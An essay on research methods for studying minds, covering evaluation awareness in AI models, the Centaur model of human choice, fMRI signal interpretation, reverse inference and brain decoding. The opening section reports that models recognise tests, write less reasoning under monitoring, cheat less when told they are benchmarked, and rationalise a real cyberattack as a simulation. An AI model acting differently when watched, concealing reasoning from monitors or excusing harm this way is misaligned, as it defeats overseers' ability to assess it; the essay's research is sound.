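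Language models are starting to pose a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee them are weakening. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which makes it harder to treat that text as thinking aloud.

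A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test, and linked these signs to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

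The effect can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a difference, and the correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions. This is close to what Orne described, because beliefs about the purpose of the test mattered more than knowing it was a test. Some models may fail a safety test because they have misunderstood its purpose.

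A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems to point the other way. peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark for agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The two results may be compatible, because the line also hints at the purpose. But peralice tested only one situation over a couple of days and calls the work very tentative.

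Suspecting that a situation is fake can also serve as an excuse for harmful behaviour. Some participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments said afterwards that they had doubted the electric shocks were real. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during an AISI test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called the situation a simulation.

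Psychologists deal with demand characteristics by inventing cover stories and questioning participants afterwards, but they can't make someone forget an experiment and take it again. Researchers can run a model repeatedly from the same starting point and change only the stated purpose of the experiment, as Hsu and Arnesen did. But a language model has read more about experimental design than most human participants have, so it may be better at guessing what an experiment is testing.

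### Centaur and the limits of prediction

One response to the limits of single experiments is to collect many of them and look for a model that predicts behaviour in them all. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) turned 160 psychological experiments, including gambling games and memory tests, into plain text. The collection, called Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and from what the participant had already seen and done. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. They presented the resulting model, Centaur, in *Nature* in 2025.

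They tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back, and scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before the extra training and 0.56 for the task-specific models that psychologists had developed. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the task-specific models about 57%. Centaur also did well when the team changed the story around a familiar task, replacing spaceships with magic carpets, and on logical reasoning problems, which Psych-101 did not cover.

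The preprint's title described Centaur as "a foundation model of human cognition". The title in *Nature* described it only as a model to "predict and capture" cognition, and Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that the published claims were more modest. Pirolli still objects that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition, towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related point that comparing outputs alone could give the same rating to a system that thinks and one that doesn't. On this view, Centaur's supporters assume functionalism, the position that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of.

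Even someone who accepts functionalism can want to know which procedure produces the choices, and prediction can't always settle that. Perfect predictions of Sternberg's reaction times would not decide between a serial search and a parallel one with shared capacity. The specialised models predict less accurately than Centaur, but each specifies a procedure that further experiments can refute, as Sternberg's equal slopes counted against a search that stops at the first match.

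Other critics tested Centaur's behaviour directly. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and that it gave reaction times of one millisecond. The reaction times are weak evidence, because Centaur's developers had trained it to predict choices. The digit recall is stronger evidence, because limited memory shapes many human choices. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always choose the letter J, but Centaur often still predicted what the original participants had chosen. Its predictions seem to have depended partly on patterns in the participants' earlier choices, and little on what the task was.

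Centaur may be more useful as a benchmark for explanations. In the *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. They started with a simple rule proposed by another language model, in which people count the favourable ratings and use the best expert to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In some of these, people had followed the best expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed the best expert's rating together with the number of favourable ratings predicted the choices about as well as Centaur, and a psychologist can write it down and test it on new participants.

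## How closely does the fMRI signal follow neural activity?

Psychologists often use fMRI to distinguish between mental procedures that lead to the same choices, since these may use different parts of the brain. But the scanner detects blood oxygen, which is several steps away from the firing of neurons, so what a scan reveals about neurons depends on how reliably each step follows from the one before.

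### From neurons to an image

Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured most of these steps in the same people. In a scanner, forty healthy adults completed number sequences such as 33, 38, 48, where the next number is 63. In a control task, they only judged whether the first letter in a row was a vowel. In the areas where the BOLD signal was higher during arithmetic, the average changes show how the process normally works.

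Active neurons need more energy, mostly to pump ions back across their membranes after synaptic signals and spikes. They get nearly all of it by burning glucose with oxygen. Active cells also release substances that widen nearby small arteries, which increases blood flow. During arithmetic, oxygen use in the active areas rose by 3.1%, while blood flow rose by 6.5%, about twice as much.

This surplus of blood makes the fMRI signal possible. The quantities are related as follows:

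oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen content of arterial blood × fraction extracted

On average, the cortex extracts about 39% of the oxygen in the blood passing through it. If flow rises by 6.5% and oxygen use by only 3.1%, the fraction extracted falls to 39% × 1.031 / 1.065, or about 37.8%. The blood leaving the area therefore contains more oxygen than before, even though the neurons are using more.

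The scanner can detect this because haemoglobin, the iron-rich protein that carries oxygen in the blood, becomes weakly magnetic when it gives up its oxygen. A strong magnet aligns the hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water, and a radio pulse tips them so that they rotate in step and give off a radio signal. Within tens of milliseconds, the nuclei drift out of step and the signal fades. Haemoglobin without oxygen disturbs the local magnetic field and speeds up this drift, as the physicist Robert Turner explains in The Scientist's *Demystifying BOLD fMRI Data*. Epp and colleagues' scanner read the signal 30 milliseconds after the pulse, when it is slightly stronger in voxels with less of this haemoglobin. The signal differed by an average of 0.37% between arithmetic and the control task.

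To make a coloured fMRI image, researchers subtract the signal in one condition from the signal in another in each voxel, then colour the voxels where the difference passes a statistical test. A coloured patch therefore marks a difference between the two conditions, and an uncoloured area may be active in both. The signal has no standard physical unit. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* (Vértes, Rittman and colleagues, 2016) notes that raw fMRI data typically contain more noise than signal. Head movements of about a millimetre can be a serious source of that noise.

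### Seconds and millimetres

A spike lasts about a millisecond. According to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* (Meyer-Baese, Watters and Keilholz, 2022), the blood response in people usually peaks five to six seconds after the neural activity, though the delay varies. At 150 words a minute, a common pace for audiobooks, a listener hears 12 to 15 words in five to six seconds. "The capital of France is Paris" takes less than two and a half seconds at that pace, so the sentence ends well before the response to its first word peaks.

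The responses to successive words overlap and roughly add up. Researchers can partly separate them by varying the order and spacing of events, because the response has a fairly regular shape within one brain area. But they can't recover every quick mental step this way. For example, a search of six remembered digits in Sternberg's task takes about 228 milliseconds, and it could produce the same blood response whether people compare the digits one at a time or all at once.

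The number of neurons in a voxel is harder to pin down than it should be, partly because some estimates include other cells. Vértes and colleagues mention one to two million "neurons and other cells" for a voxel of about one cubic millimetre. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* gives a million or so brain cells for a voxel of unstated size. An actual count comes from Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues, who in 2024 reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex from electron microscope images. It contained roughly 57,000 cells, of which about 16,000 were neurons, and 150 million synapses. For a voxel three millimetres on a side, filled with the same tissue, this gives:

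27 mm³ × 16,000 neurons per mm³ ≈ 430,000 neurons

The same voxel would contain about 1.5 million cells of all kinds and four billion synapses. A million or so cells is therefore a fair estimate for a voxel of this size, and Vértes and colleagues' figure looks far too high for one cubic millimetre. However, the count comes from one small sample, and neurons are more densely packed in some areas than in others. The cortex is also only two to four millimetres thick, so many real voxels include some white matter or fluid.

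Stronger magnets allow smaller voxels. Meyer-Baese and colleagues give typical sizes of three to four millimetres at 1.5 to 3 tesla, and 0.4 to 0.5 millimetres at 7 tesla and above. A half-millimetre cube of Shapson-Coe's tissue would contain about 2,000 neurons. But a smaller voxel gives a weaker signal. Blood also carries the oxygen change away from the active neurons into larger veins, so part of the signal may come from a vessel on the surface of the cortex.

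### Input, output and inhibition

The neurophysiologist Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues compared the BOLD signal with neural activity by recording from electrodes in the visual cortex of monkeys during fMRI. An electrode picks up fast fluctuations, above about 500 cycles a second, from the spikes of neurons within 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres. It also picks up slower fluctuations, below about 250 cycles a second, called the local field potential, which mostly reflects activity around the synapses of neurons up to three millimetres away.

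Spiking and the local field potential both rose and fell with the BOLD signal, and the local field potential predicted it only somewhat better. Logothetis (2012) explains in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* that the more telling evidence came from cases in which the neurons fired no spikes. The local field potential still responded to the stimulus, and the blood response was as strong as ever. Logothetis concludes that the BOLD signal reflects the input to an area and the processing within it more than the area's output.

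An area can therefore appear active in a scan while sending out no more spikes than before. Its input also may not come from the senses. Fewer than 5% of the synapses on the cortex's main output cells come from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, and most of the rest come from other cells in the cortex. A response in a visual area could reflect what someone is seeing or feedback from areas involved in attention and memory, and researchers can't easily tell which from the signal.

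The BOLD signal also can't reliably separate excitation from inhibition, because both affect energy use. If the two increase in proportion, the signal may rise while the area's output stays the same. When inhibition outweighs excitation, the signal can rise or fall. In a part of the cat's brainstem that processes sound, inhibition reduced spiking but increased metabolism. In the visual cortex of monkeys, the BOLD signal and spiking fell together. Logothetis suggests that the outcome depends on how the inhibition works. If it cuts off an area's input, the local circuits process less and use less energy. If it blocks only the output, the cells still receive and process input, which uses energy.

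A further problem is that neurons in the same voxel can respond to different things. If half of them respond to faces and the other half to tools, switching from pictures of faces to pictures of tools would change which neurons fire but might leave the voxel's total activity the same. The voxel's blood supply will also hardly change if only a hundred of its 430,000 neurons fire at the sight of Halle Berry. Logothetis warns that when so few neurons carry the relevant information, slow changes in attention or motivation may dominate the signal. For the same reason, a stronger response in one area than in another doesn't show that the first area matters more to the task. He thinks better scanners are unlikely to solve these problems, because the problems come from the way the brain is organised.

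Two recent studies of mice suggest that blood flow in the brain depends on more than the total amount of neural activity. Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which proposes that blood flow depends on the interplay of two groups of brain cells, and that the balance between them shifts with arousal, meaning how alert the animal is. EARA's *Mice study changes paradigm for brain imaging* attributes the other study to the University of Montreal. Andrews (2026), in *A New View on Neurovascular Coupling*, reports that touch and pain in that study produced different vascular responses in the cortex despite similar overall neuronal activity, and points to the layout of the blood vessels. If this is also true of people, a stronger fMRI signal for pain than for touch may partly reflect a difference in blood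 vessels.

### The dispute over oxygen use

The standard interpretation of fMRI assumes that blood flow changes more than oxygen use. An equation called the Davis model predicts what happens when it doesn't. With the constants that Epp and colleagues took from earlier research, the equation is:

signal change = 5.5% × (1 − *C*¹·³ / *F*¹·⁰⁷)

*C* and *F* are oxygen use and blood flow, each divided by its baseline value. If oxygen use rises by 23% and flow by 46%, the signal rises by about 0.7%. If oxygen use rises by 23% but flow rises by only 5%, the signal falls by 1.3%.

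Epp and colleagues measured how often this happens in people by comparing the directions of the BOLD response and the change in oxygen use in each voxel with a significant BOLD response. The two were opposite in about 40% of these voxels. For arithmetic compared with the letter task, the share was 31% among positive responses and 66% among negative ones. When participants recalled events from their own lives instead of doing arithmetic, the shares were 12% and 54%. The mismatches occurred throughout the cortex, and strong BOLD responses were as likely to be mismatched as weak ones. In voxels with a mismatch, the tissue seemed to meet changes in oxygen demand mainly by extracting more or less oxygen from the blood, with smaller changes in blood flow than the standard account predicts.

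The most striking results came from voxels where the signal rose during the memory task and fell during arithmetic, both compared with the letter task:

| Average change | Recalling a memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD signal | +0.32% | −0.29% |
| Blood flow | +5.94% | −0.47% |
| Oxygen use | +3.54% | +1.68% |

A researcher who had only the BOLD signal would conclude that arithmetic made these voxels less active, although their estimated oxygen use went up. Many of these voxels belong to the default mode network, a set of areas where the signal typically falls when people turn to a demanding task. Researchers often describe this fall as the network switching off.

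The university's announcement made stronger claims than the paper. TUM's *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator of the brain's energy* (2025) says that an increased signal goes with reduced brain activity in around 40% of cases, but the paper's figures for increased signals are 31% and 12% in the comparisons above. Epp also said in the announcement that the results could lead to "opposite interpretations" of many of the tens of thousands of existing fMRI studies.

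Critics suspected that much of the mismatch was noise. When a true change is small and the measurement is imprecise, the measured change often has the wrong sign by chance. The neuroscientist Alexander Huth simulated this with effect sizes from the study and a moderate amount of noise. In his simulation, the true changes in BOLD signal and oxygen use always went in the same direction, but the measured changes went in opposite directions in about 40% of cases.

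In *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, Goltermann and colleagues (2026) then reanalysed the original data, which Epp's team had made public. They had complete data for 38 of the 40 participants. When they compared group averages, as the original team had done, they also found a mismatch in about 35% of voxels. But participants varied widely. In a typical voxel, the BOLD signal and oxygen use changed in the same direction in only about 54% of participants, close to the 50% expected by chance.

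They next tested whether the average change in oxygen use in each voxel differed reliably from zero. In 77.2% of the voxels it did not, so they classified only the remainder:

| BOLD response | Oxygen use agreed | Oxygen use opposed | No reliable change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Negative | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |
| All | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |

Among the voxels they could classify, 98% of the positive responses agreed with oxygen use, but only about 10% of the negative responses did. Epp and colleagues had found a similar contrast. When they kept only voxels with significant changes in flow or oxygen use and excluded those dominated by large vessels, the mismatch was 11–29% for positive responses and 68–78% for negative ones. The teams disagree about the overall figure of 40%, but both of their stricter analyses suggest that a rise in the signal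 is a much better guide to oxygen use than a fall.

eLife's editors judged the findings important for all studies of brain function that use BOLD fMRI, though the reviewers had reservations. One objected that a change too uncertain to classify is not evidence that the standard interpretation is right. Oxygen use in those voxels may really have stayed the same, or the study may have been too small to detect a change. The other asked whether Goltermann and colleagues had found fewer mismatches partly because they selected voxels and calculated oxygen use differently. Epp and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the reanalysis.

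Even the result for negative responses could be partly an artefact. Epp and colleagues calculated oxygen use in each voxel partly from the BOLD signal. Their calculation treats a fall in the signal as a sign that the tissue extracted a larger share of the oxygen, so calculated oxygen use rises unless measured blood flow falls enough to compensate. An undetected small drop in flow would therefore produce a false increase in oxygen use. This error could affect most participants in the same way, and a test of consistency would then not detect it. One eLife reviewer suspected that the timing of the measurement had led the team to underestimate flow in some voxels.

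Epp and colleagues considered this possibility. The drops in blood flow that they did detect matched the pattern in an earlier study using positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks radioactive substances in the body. Other researchers have combined PET with fMRI and found that the default mode network's use of glucose does not simply follow its BOLD signal. Those studies measured metabolism differently, so errors in Epp's method probably don't explain the whole mismatch.

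Neither team recorded neurons directly. Both inferred neural activity from oxygen measurements, but inhibition also uses oxygen. Even a perfect measure of oxygen use would therefore show only whether the default mode network uses less energy during arithmetic, not whether its neurons send fewer signals to the rest of the brain.

### The whole brain in healthy people

Despite these problems, Vértes and colleagues consider fMRI remarkably safe and a highly reliable marker of how brain regions respond to many kinds of task. It requires no surgery, and the usual BOLD scan needs no injection or radioactive tracer, so researchers can scan healthy people and scan the same person more than once. *Strengths and Limits of fMRI studies on the brain* (Bownds, 2008) quotes Logothetis, who says one of fMRI's main advantages is that it can show the entire network of brain areas engaged in a task.

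Electrodes give far better detail than fMRI, but someone has to decide where to put them, and no surgeon could have placed them in all the areas that responded in Epp and colleagues' study. Their scanner recorded a BOLD image of most of the brain every 1.2 seconds, and 53% of the voxels in the cortex's grey matter responded to arithmetic, the memory task or both.

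## Can fMRI show what a person is thinking?

Even if the BOLD signal followed neural activity perfectly, researchers would still have to work out which mental process the activity belonged to. The oldest method is subtraction, which applies Donders's approach to brain activity instead of reaction time. The experimenter compares scans from two tasks that differ by one mental step and attributes the difference in activity to that step.

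In 1988 Steven Petersen, Michael Posner and colleagues used PET to make a series of such comparisons. Their participants looked at a small cross, then at nouns, then said the nouns aloud, and finally named a use for each one, such as "pound" for "hammer". Subtracting each scan from the next was supposed to isolate seeing a word, saying it and thinking about its meaning. Like Donders's method, this relies on what psychologists call pure insertion, the assumption that adding a step leaves the others unchanged. But someone who has to think of a use for a hammer may also read the word more attentively, and the extra activity in visual areas would then look like part of finding a meaning.

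Karl Friston and colleagues showed in 1996 how to test the assumption. The experimenter varies two steps, A and B, independently, which gives four conditions, and calculates for each voxel:

interaction = both steps − A alone − B alone + neither step

Friston's team varied whether people saw objects and whether they had to name what they saw. If these steps don't affect each other, the brain's response to objects should be the same with and without naming. In part of the temporal lobe, naming changed that response, so simply subtracting the activity in one task from the activity in another would have given different answers depending on which pair of tasks the team compared.

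Subtraction can also cancel out nearly everything of interest. In *Towards Semantic Brain Mapping Methodology Based on a Multidimensional Markup*, people listened to Russian texts about nature, technical devices and human identity in conflict situations. Brain activity differed only minimally between the three kinds of text, presumably because understanding any text involves much the same processes. The researchers found more when they tracked categories of meaning, such as conflict or social life, as they came up in the texts.

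### From an active area to a mental process

In these experiments, researchers choose a mental step and look for the brain areas it engages. In reverse inference, they see activity in an area and conclude that a particular mental process took place, because earlier studies found the area active during that process. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) cites a study of rats in which the striatum, an area associated with reward, responded more to suckling pups than to cocaine. The researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". That would follow only if nothing except reward could activate the striatum. Poldrack admits that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, explains unexpected activity in this way.

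He treats the inference as a matter of probability, using Bayes' rule:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Here P(process) is the prior, the probability that the task engages the process, as judged before the scan. P(activity) is the overall probability that the area is active, with or without the process. Suppose that an area is active in 60% of tasks that use a process and in 30% of those that do not, and that the prior is 0.5. Then:

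P(process | activity) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

The scan has moved the researcher from even odds to two to one, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the process never took place.

Poldrack estimated real values from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He chose a 20-millimetre cube in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). More than half of the comparisons that activated it therefore had nothing to do with language. The ratio of the two percentages, about 2.3, is the Bayes factor, the number by which the scan multiplies the odds. By convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence. A cube only 4 millimetres wide at the same spot did better, with a factor of 4.5:

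| Evidence | Prior 0.2 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (factor 2) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 20 mm cube in Broca's area (factor 2.3) | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 4 mm cube in Broca's area (factor 4.5) | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The prior probability that a process is occurring matters as much as the scan. It tends to be low in reverse inference, because people usually want to detect a process that the task was not designed to involve. These estimates are also rough, because BrainMap sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "attention", whereas psychologists usually want to detect something much more specific.

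Researchers can raise the prior with evidence from behaviour. Poldrack's example is a 2001 study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who scanned people considering moral dilemmas. Personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, produced more activity in areas that the team associated with emotion. People also took longer to call such acts appropriate than to call them inappropriate, as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. But in 2009 Jonathan McGuire, Max Coltheart and colleagues reanalysed the reaction times and traced the difference to a few of the dilemmas. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* argues that the scans barely test Greene's theory because the areas involved take part in many processes.

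Another common reverse inference was that activity in the anterior cingulate, an area near the midline of the brain, showed mental conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* reports that researchers later found that plain effort activates the same region, but it calls rejecting all reverse inference too pessimistic. Poldrack's arithmetic supports this. Two independent findings that each multiply the odds by 2.3 would together multiply them by more than five, although two findings from the same scan are rarely independent.

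### Information in a pattern of voxels

An area's average response leaves out the differences between its voxels. Suppose one voxel contains slightly more neurons that respond to faces, and its neighbour slightly more that respond to tools. When the pictures change from faces to tools, the average may stay the same while the pattern reverses. Multivoxel decoding looks for such patterns. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* (Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual form. A program called a classifier computes a weighted sum of the voxel values, as an artificial unit does with its inputs, and adds a constant. A positive total means "face" and a negative one "tool". An algorithm chooses the weights and the constant from scans with known labels, and the researchers then test the classifier on scans that the algorithm did not use. They need these extra scans because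 each scan has so many voxels that some choice of weights will nearly always separate a few dozen examples, even if the voxels contain only noise.

If a decoder succeeds on new scans, the voxels carry information about the pictures, but the rest of the brain may not use that information, or even be able to. In 2007 Mark Williams, Sabrina Dang and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people who were telling shapes apart. They could decode the kind of shape from early visual areas and from a higher area that responds to objects, but only the higher area gave better decoding on trials that people got right. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein cite this experiment in *Decoding the Brain* as early evidence that behaviour draws on only part of the information an experimenter can decode.

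Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, mapped where in the brain decodable information is also related to behaviour. They used two sets of scans, each from 15 people who had looked at pictures of animate things, such as faces and animals, and inanimate things, such as tools and plants. At each voxel, they trained a classifier to tell animate from inanimate using activity in the surrounding cluster of voxels. They then measured how far each picture's pattern lay from the classifier's boundary. If the brain uses a similar boundary, pictures far from it should be easy to sort and those close to it hard. They therefore checked whether 50 other people, who had sorted the same pictures online, responded faster to pictures farther from the boundary.

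| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels where animacy was decodable | 11,745 | 8,824 |
| Voxels where distance predicted reaction time, animate pictures | 6,410 | 2,015 |
| Voxels where distance predicted reaction time, inanimate pictures | 0 | 0 |

The gap was wider for other distinctions. The team could tell humans from animals at 4,863 voxels, but distance did not predict reaction time at any of them. Someone with only the decoding map would greatly overestimate how much of the brain contributes to such judgements.

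The test can also miss information that the brain has. People easily sort pictures of tools and plants, so the brain must have usable information about them, but the test found none. One possible reason is that the people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task at the centre of the screen instead of sorting the pictures. Where distance did predict reaction time, the result is still a correlation, as Grootswagers and colleagues stress.

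### Reconstructing sentences from scans

The most impressive decoding experiments produce whole sentences. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, distinguish three achievements that can look alike because they all produce text: picking the right item from a list of candidates, reconstructing the meaning, and transcribing the exact words. Surgical implants can support exact transcription, but fMRI cannot, because the slow blood responses to successive words overlap. According to *fMRI2GES* (2025), each response lasts about ten seconds, long enough for a listener to hear about 25 words.

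Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues found a way around this in 2023. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes how they scanned three people for 16 hours each while they listened to stories. From these scans they built an encoding model for each person, which predicts the response of every voxel to a given stretch of text. (It uses the activations of GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, and how well such models predict brain activity is a question in its own right.) To decode a new scan, the program repeatedly extends several candidate texts. GPT-1 suggests likely next words, the encoding model predicts the scan that each candidate would produce, and the program keeps the candidates with the closest match. This is Bayes' rule again:

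P(words | scan) ∝ P(words) × P(scan | words)

The language model supplies the first factor on the right and the encoding model the second.

The decoder's output sometimes contained the exact words and more often the gist. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It could also identify which of five short stories a person was silently telling, and it described some of the events in silent films. NIH reports that decoding from either of two large regions alone could reproduce most of what the whole brain yielded, and concludes that each region represents words and phrases separately. But Grootswagers and colleagues' results are a reason to treat that conclusion with caution, because the finding shows only that both regions carry the information.

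A published example can make a decoder look better than its average. On BLEU-1, a common measure of roughly the share of decoded words that also occur in the original, Tang's decoders scored between 0.23 and 0.25. Text that the language model produced without any brain data scored 0.19, because any two English stories share many words. BERTScore, which gives credit for similar meanings, rose only from 0.79 without brain data to 0.81 with it. The improvement from brain data was well beyond chance, but the language model supplied much of the fluency and some of the score. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports a BERTScore of up to 0.825 with newer language models and concludes from scores in this range that the decoded text reliably preserves the meaning. Tang's score of 0.79 without brain data suggests that such scores don't show this, although the two studies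 may have calculated the measure slightly differently.

*The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) shows that a decoder's accuracy can come from its language model rather than from the brain scans. The team fed fMRI data directly into Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, and had it pick the next word of a story from 100 options. It was right 43% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. When they replaced the scans with zeros, its accuracy was still about 43%, because the model had been predicting the next word from the preceding ones, as language models do. The team also tried Tang's method with more voxels and a larger language model, but the decoder improved only slightly.

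*MindAlign* (2026) decodes the inner speech that a picture evokes, but its decoder receives the picture as well as the scan, so researchers can tell what the brain data add only by testing the decoder without the scan. Tomoyasu Horikawa's "mind captioning" (2025) turns scans of people watching or remembering videos into written descriptions. For watched videos, the descriptions were accurate enough to pick out the right video from 100 about half the time.

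More scanning per person helps decoding. In *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues (2025) set the decoder an easier task, finding the passage someone had heard among about 2,000 candidates. They counted a success if the correct passage was among the decoder's ten best guesses. Random guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time by that measure (the paper gives 0.05%, which is the figure for a single guess).

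| Study | Scans used per person | Test | Result with brain data | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 16 hours | Share of words in common | 0.23–0.25 | 0.19 |
| Jalouzot and colleagues | 13.5 hours | Passage in top 10 of 2,000 | 27% | 0.5% |
| Jalouzot and colleagues | about 4 hours | Passage in top 10 of 2,000 | 6% | 0.5% |
| Suvakovic and colleagues | up to 16 hours | Next word from 100 | 43% | 43% |

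Accuracy was still rising at 13.5 hours. Adding data from other people did not help, probably because brains differ too much for eight participants to reveal what they have in common. More data also seems to help with faster signals. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 723 people recorded with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or magnetic sensors around the head (MEG), and decoding improved as the amount of data grew. MEG tracks brain activity by the millisecond, but its results need the same scrutiny. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) raised the share of correct first guesses in one MEG dataset from 44% to 52% just by pooling evidence across parts of the same sentence, without decoding any single part better.

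None of this works on an unwilling person. Tang's decoders failed on anyone except the person they were trained on, and participants could defeat them by naming animals or telling themselves another story. Huth told Mesa, in *What Can ChatGPT-like Language Models Tell Us About the Brain?*, that he does not consider it mind reading and that the decoder can't read memories. But decoding a person's brain responses now requires less training data from that person. *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) used 70 minutes of scans to align one person's brain responses with those of two others, then applied the others' decoders. Decoding scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance when the person had listened to stories during those scans and 8.3 when they had watched silent films, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of their own data.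 This method also requires the person to lie still and pay attention, but someone who agrees to watch silent films in a scanner might not realise that the data could help others decode language from their brain.

### False positives and small samples

Before anyone interprets an active area, they need to know that it was active. A scan of 100,000 voxels involves 100,000 statistical tests. If researchers accept every result with *p* below 0.001, and nothing is going on in the brain at all, they should expect:

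100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false positives

Neighbouring voxels tend to vary together, so false positives often form clumps that look like an active area. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100,000 tests, each voxel would have to reach *p* < 0.0000005 to keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, and this would also hide many real effects.

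In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated the problem by putting a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. At a threshold of 0.001, which many published studies then used without any correction, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared to respond to the photographs, including some in the salmon's brain. None did after either of two standard corrections. Researchers have since repeated the warning for studies of artificial networks.

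Corrections can also fail. Most studies test whether a cluster of active voxels is larger than chance would produce, rather than testing single voxels. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson checked this method on scans of 499 healthy people who had been resting. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, divided them into random groups and looked for differences, running almost three million analyses in all. There were no real effects to find, so no more than 5% of the analyses should have found a significant cluster. With the most common software and a lenient threshold for including voxels in a cluster, up to 70% did. The software used a model in which the similarity between voxels fades with distance faster than it really does. A stricter threshold reduced the error considerably, and methods that shuffled the data to estimate chance mostly avoided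 it. The paper first said that its results called some 40,000 studies into question. The researchers later withdrew that number, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the riskiest settings.

Common methods can also make activity look more precisely located than it is. Turner (2016), in *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging*, explains that researchers often blur their images to a resolution of about ten millimetres, partly so that different people's brains line up. If they then show only the voxels above a high threshold, a broad, blurred area can look like a small, sharp spot.

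The choice of analysis method affects the conclusions even when all the researchers are competent. In a study published in 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Poldrack and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people, who had accepted or refused gambles that could win or lose them money. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in part of the frontal lobe fell as the possible loss grew. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. Of the teams, 84% confirmed one hypothesis, only about 6% confirmed each of three others, and between 21% and 37% confirmed each of the remaining five. Most teams' brain maps were quite similar before they applied the final thresholds, so much of the disagreement came from turning a graded map into a yes or no.

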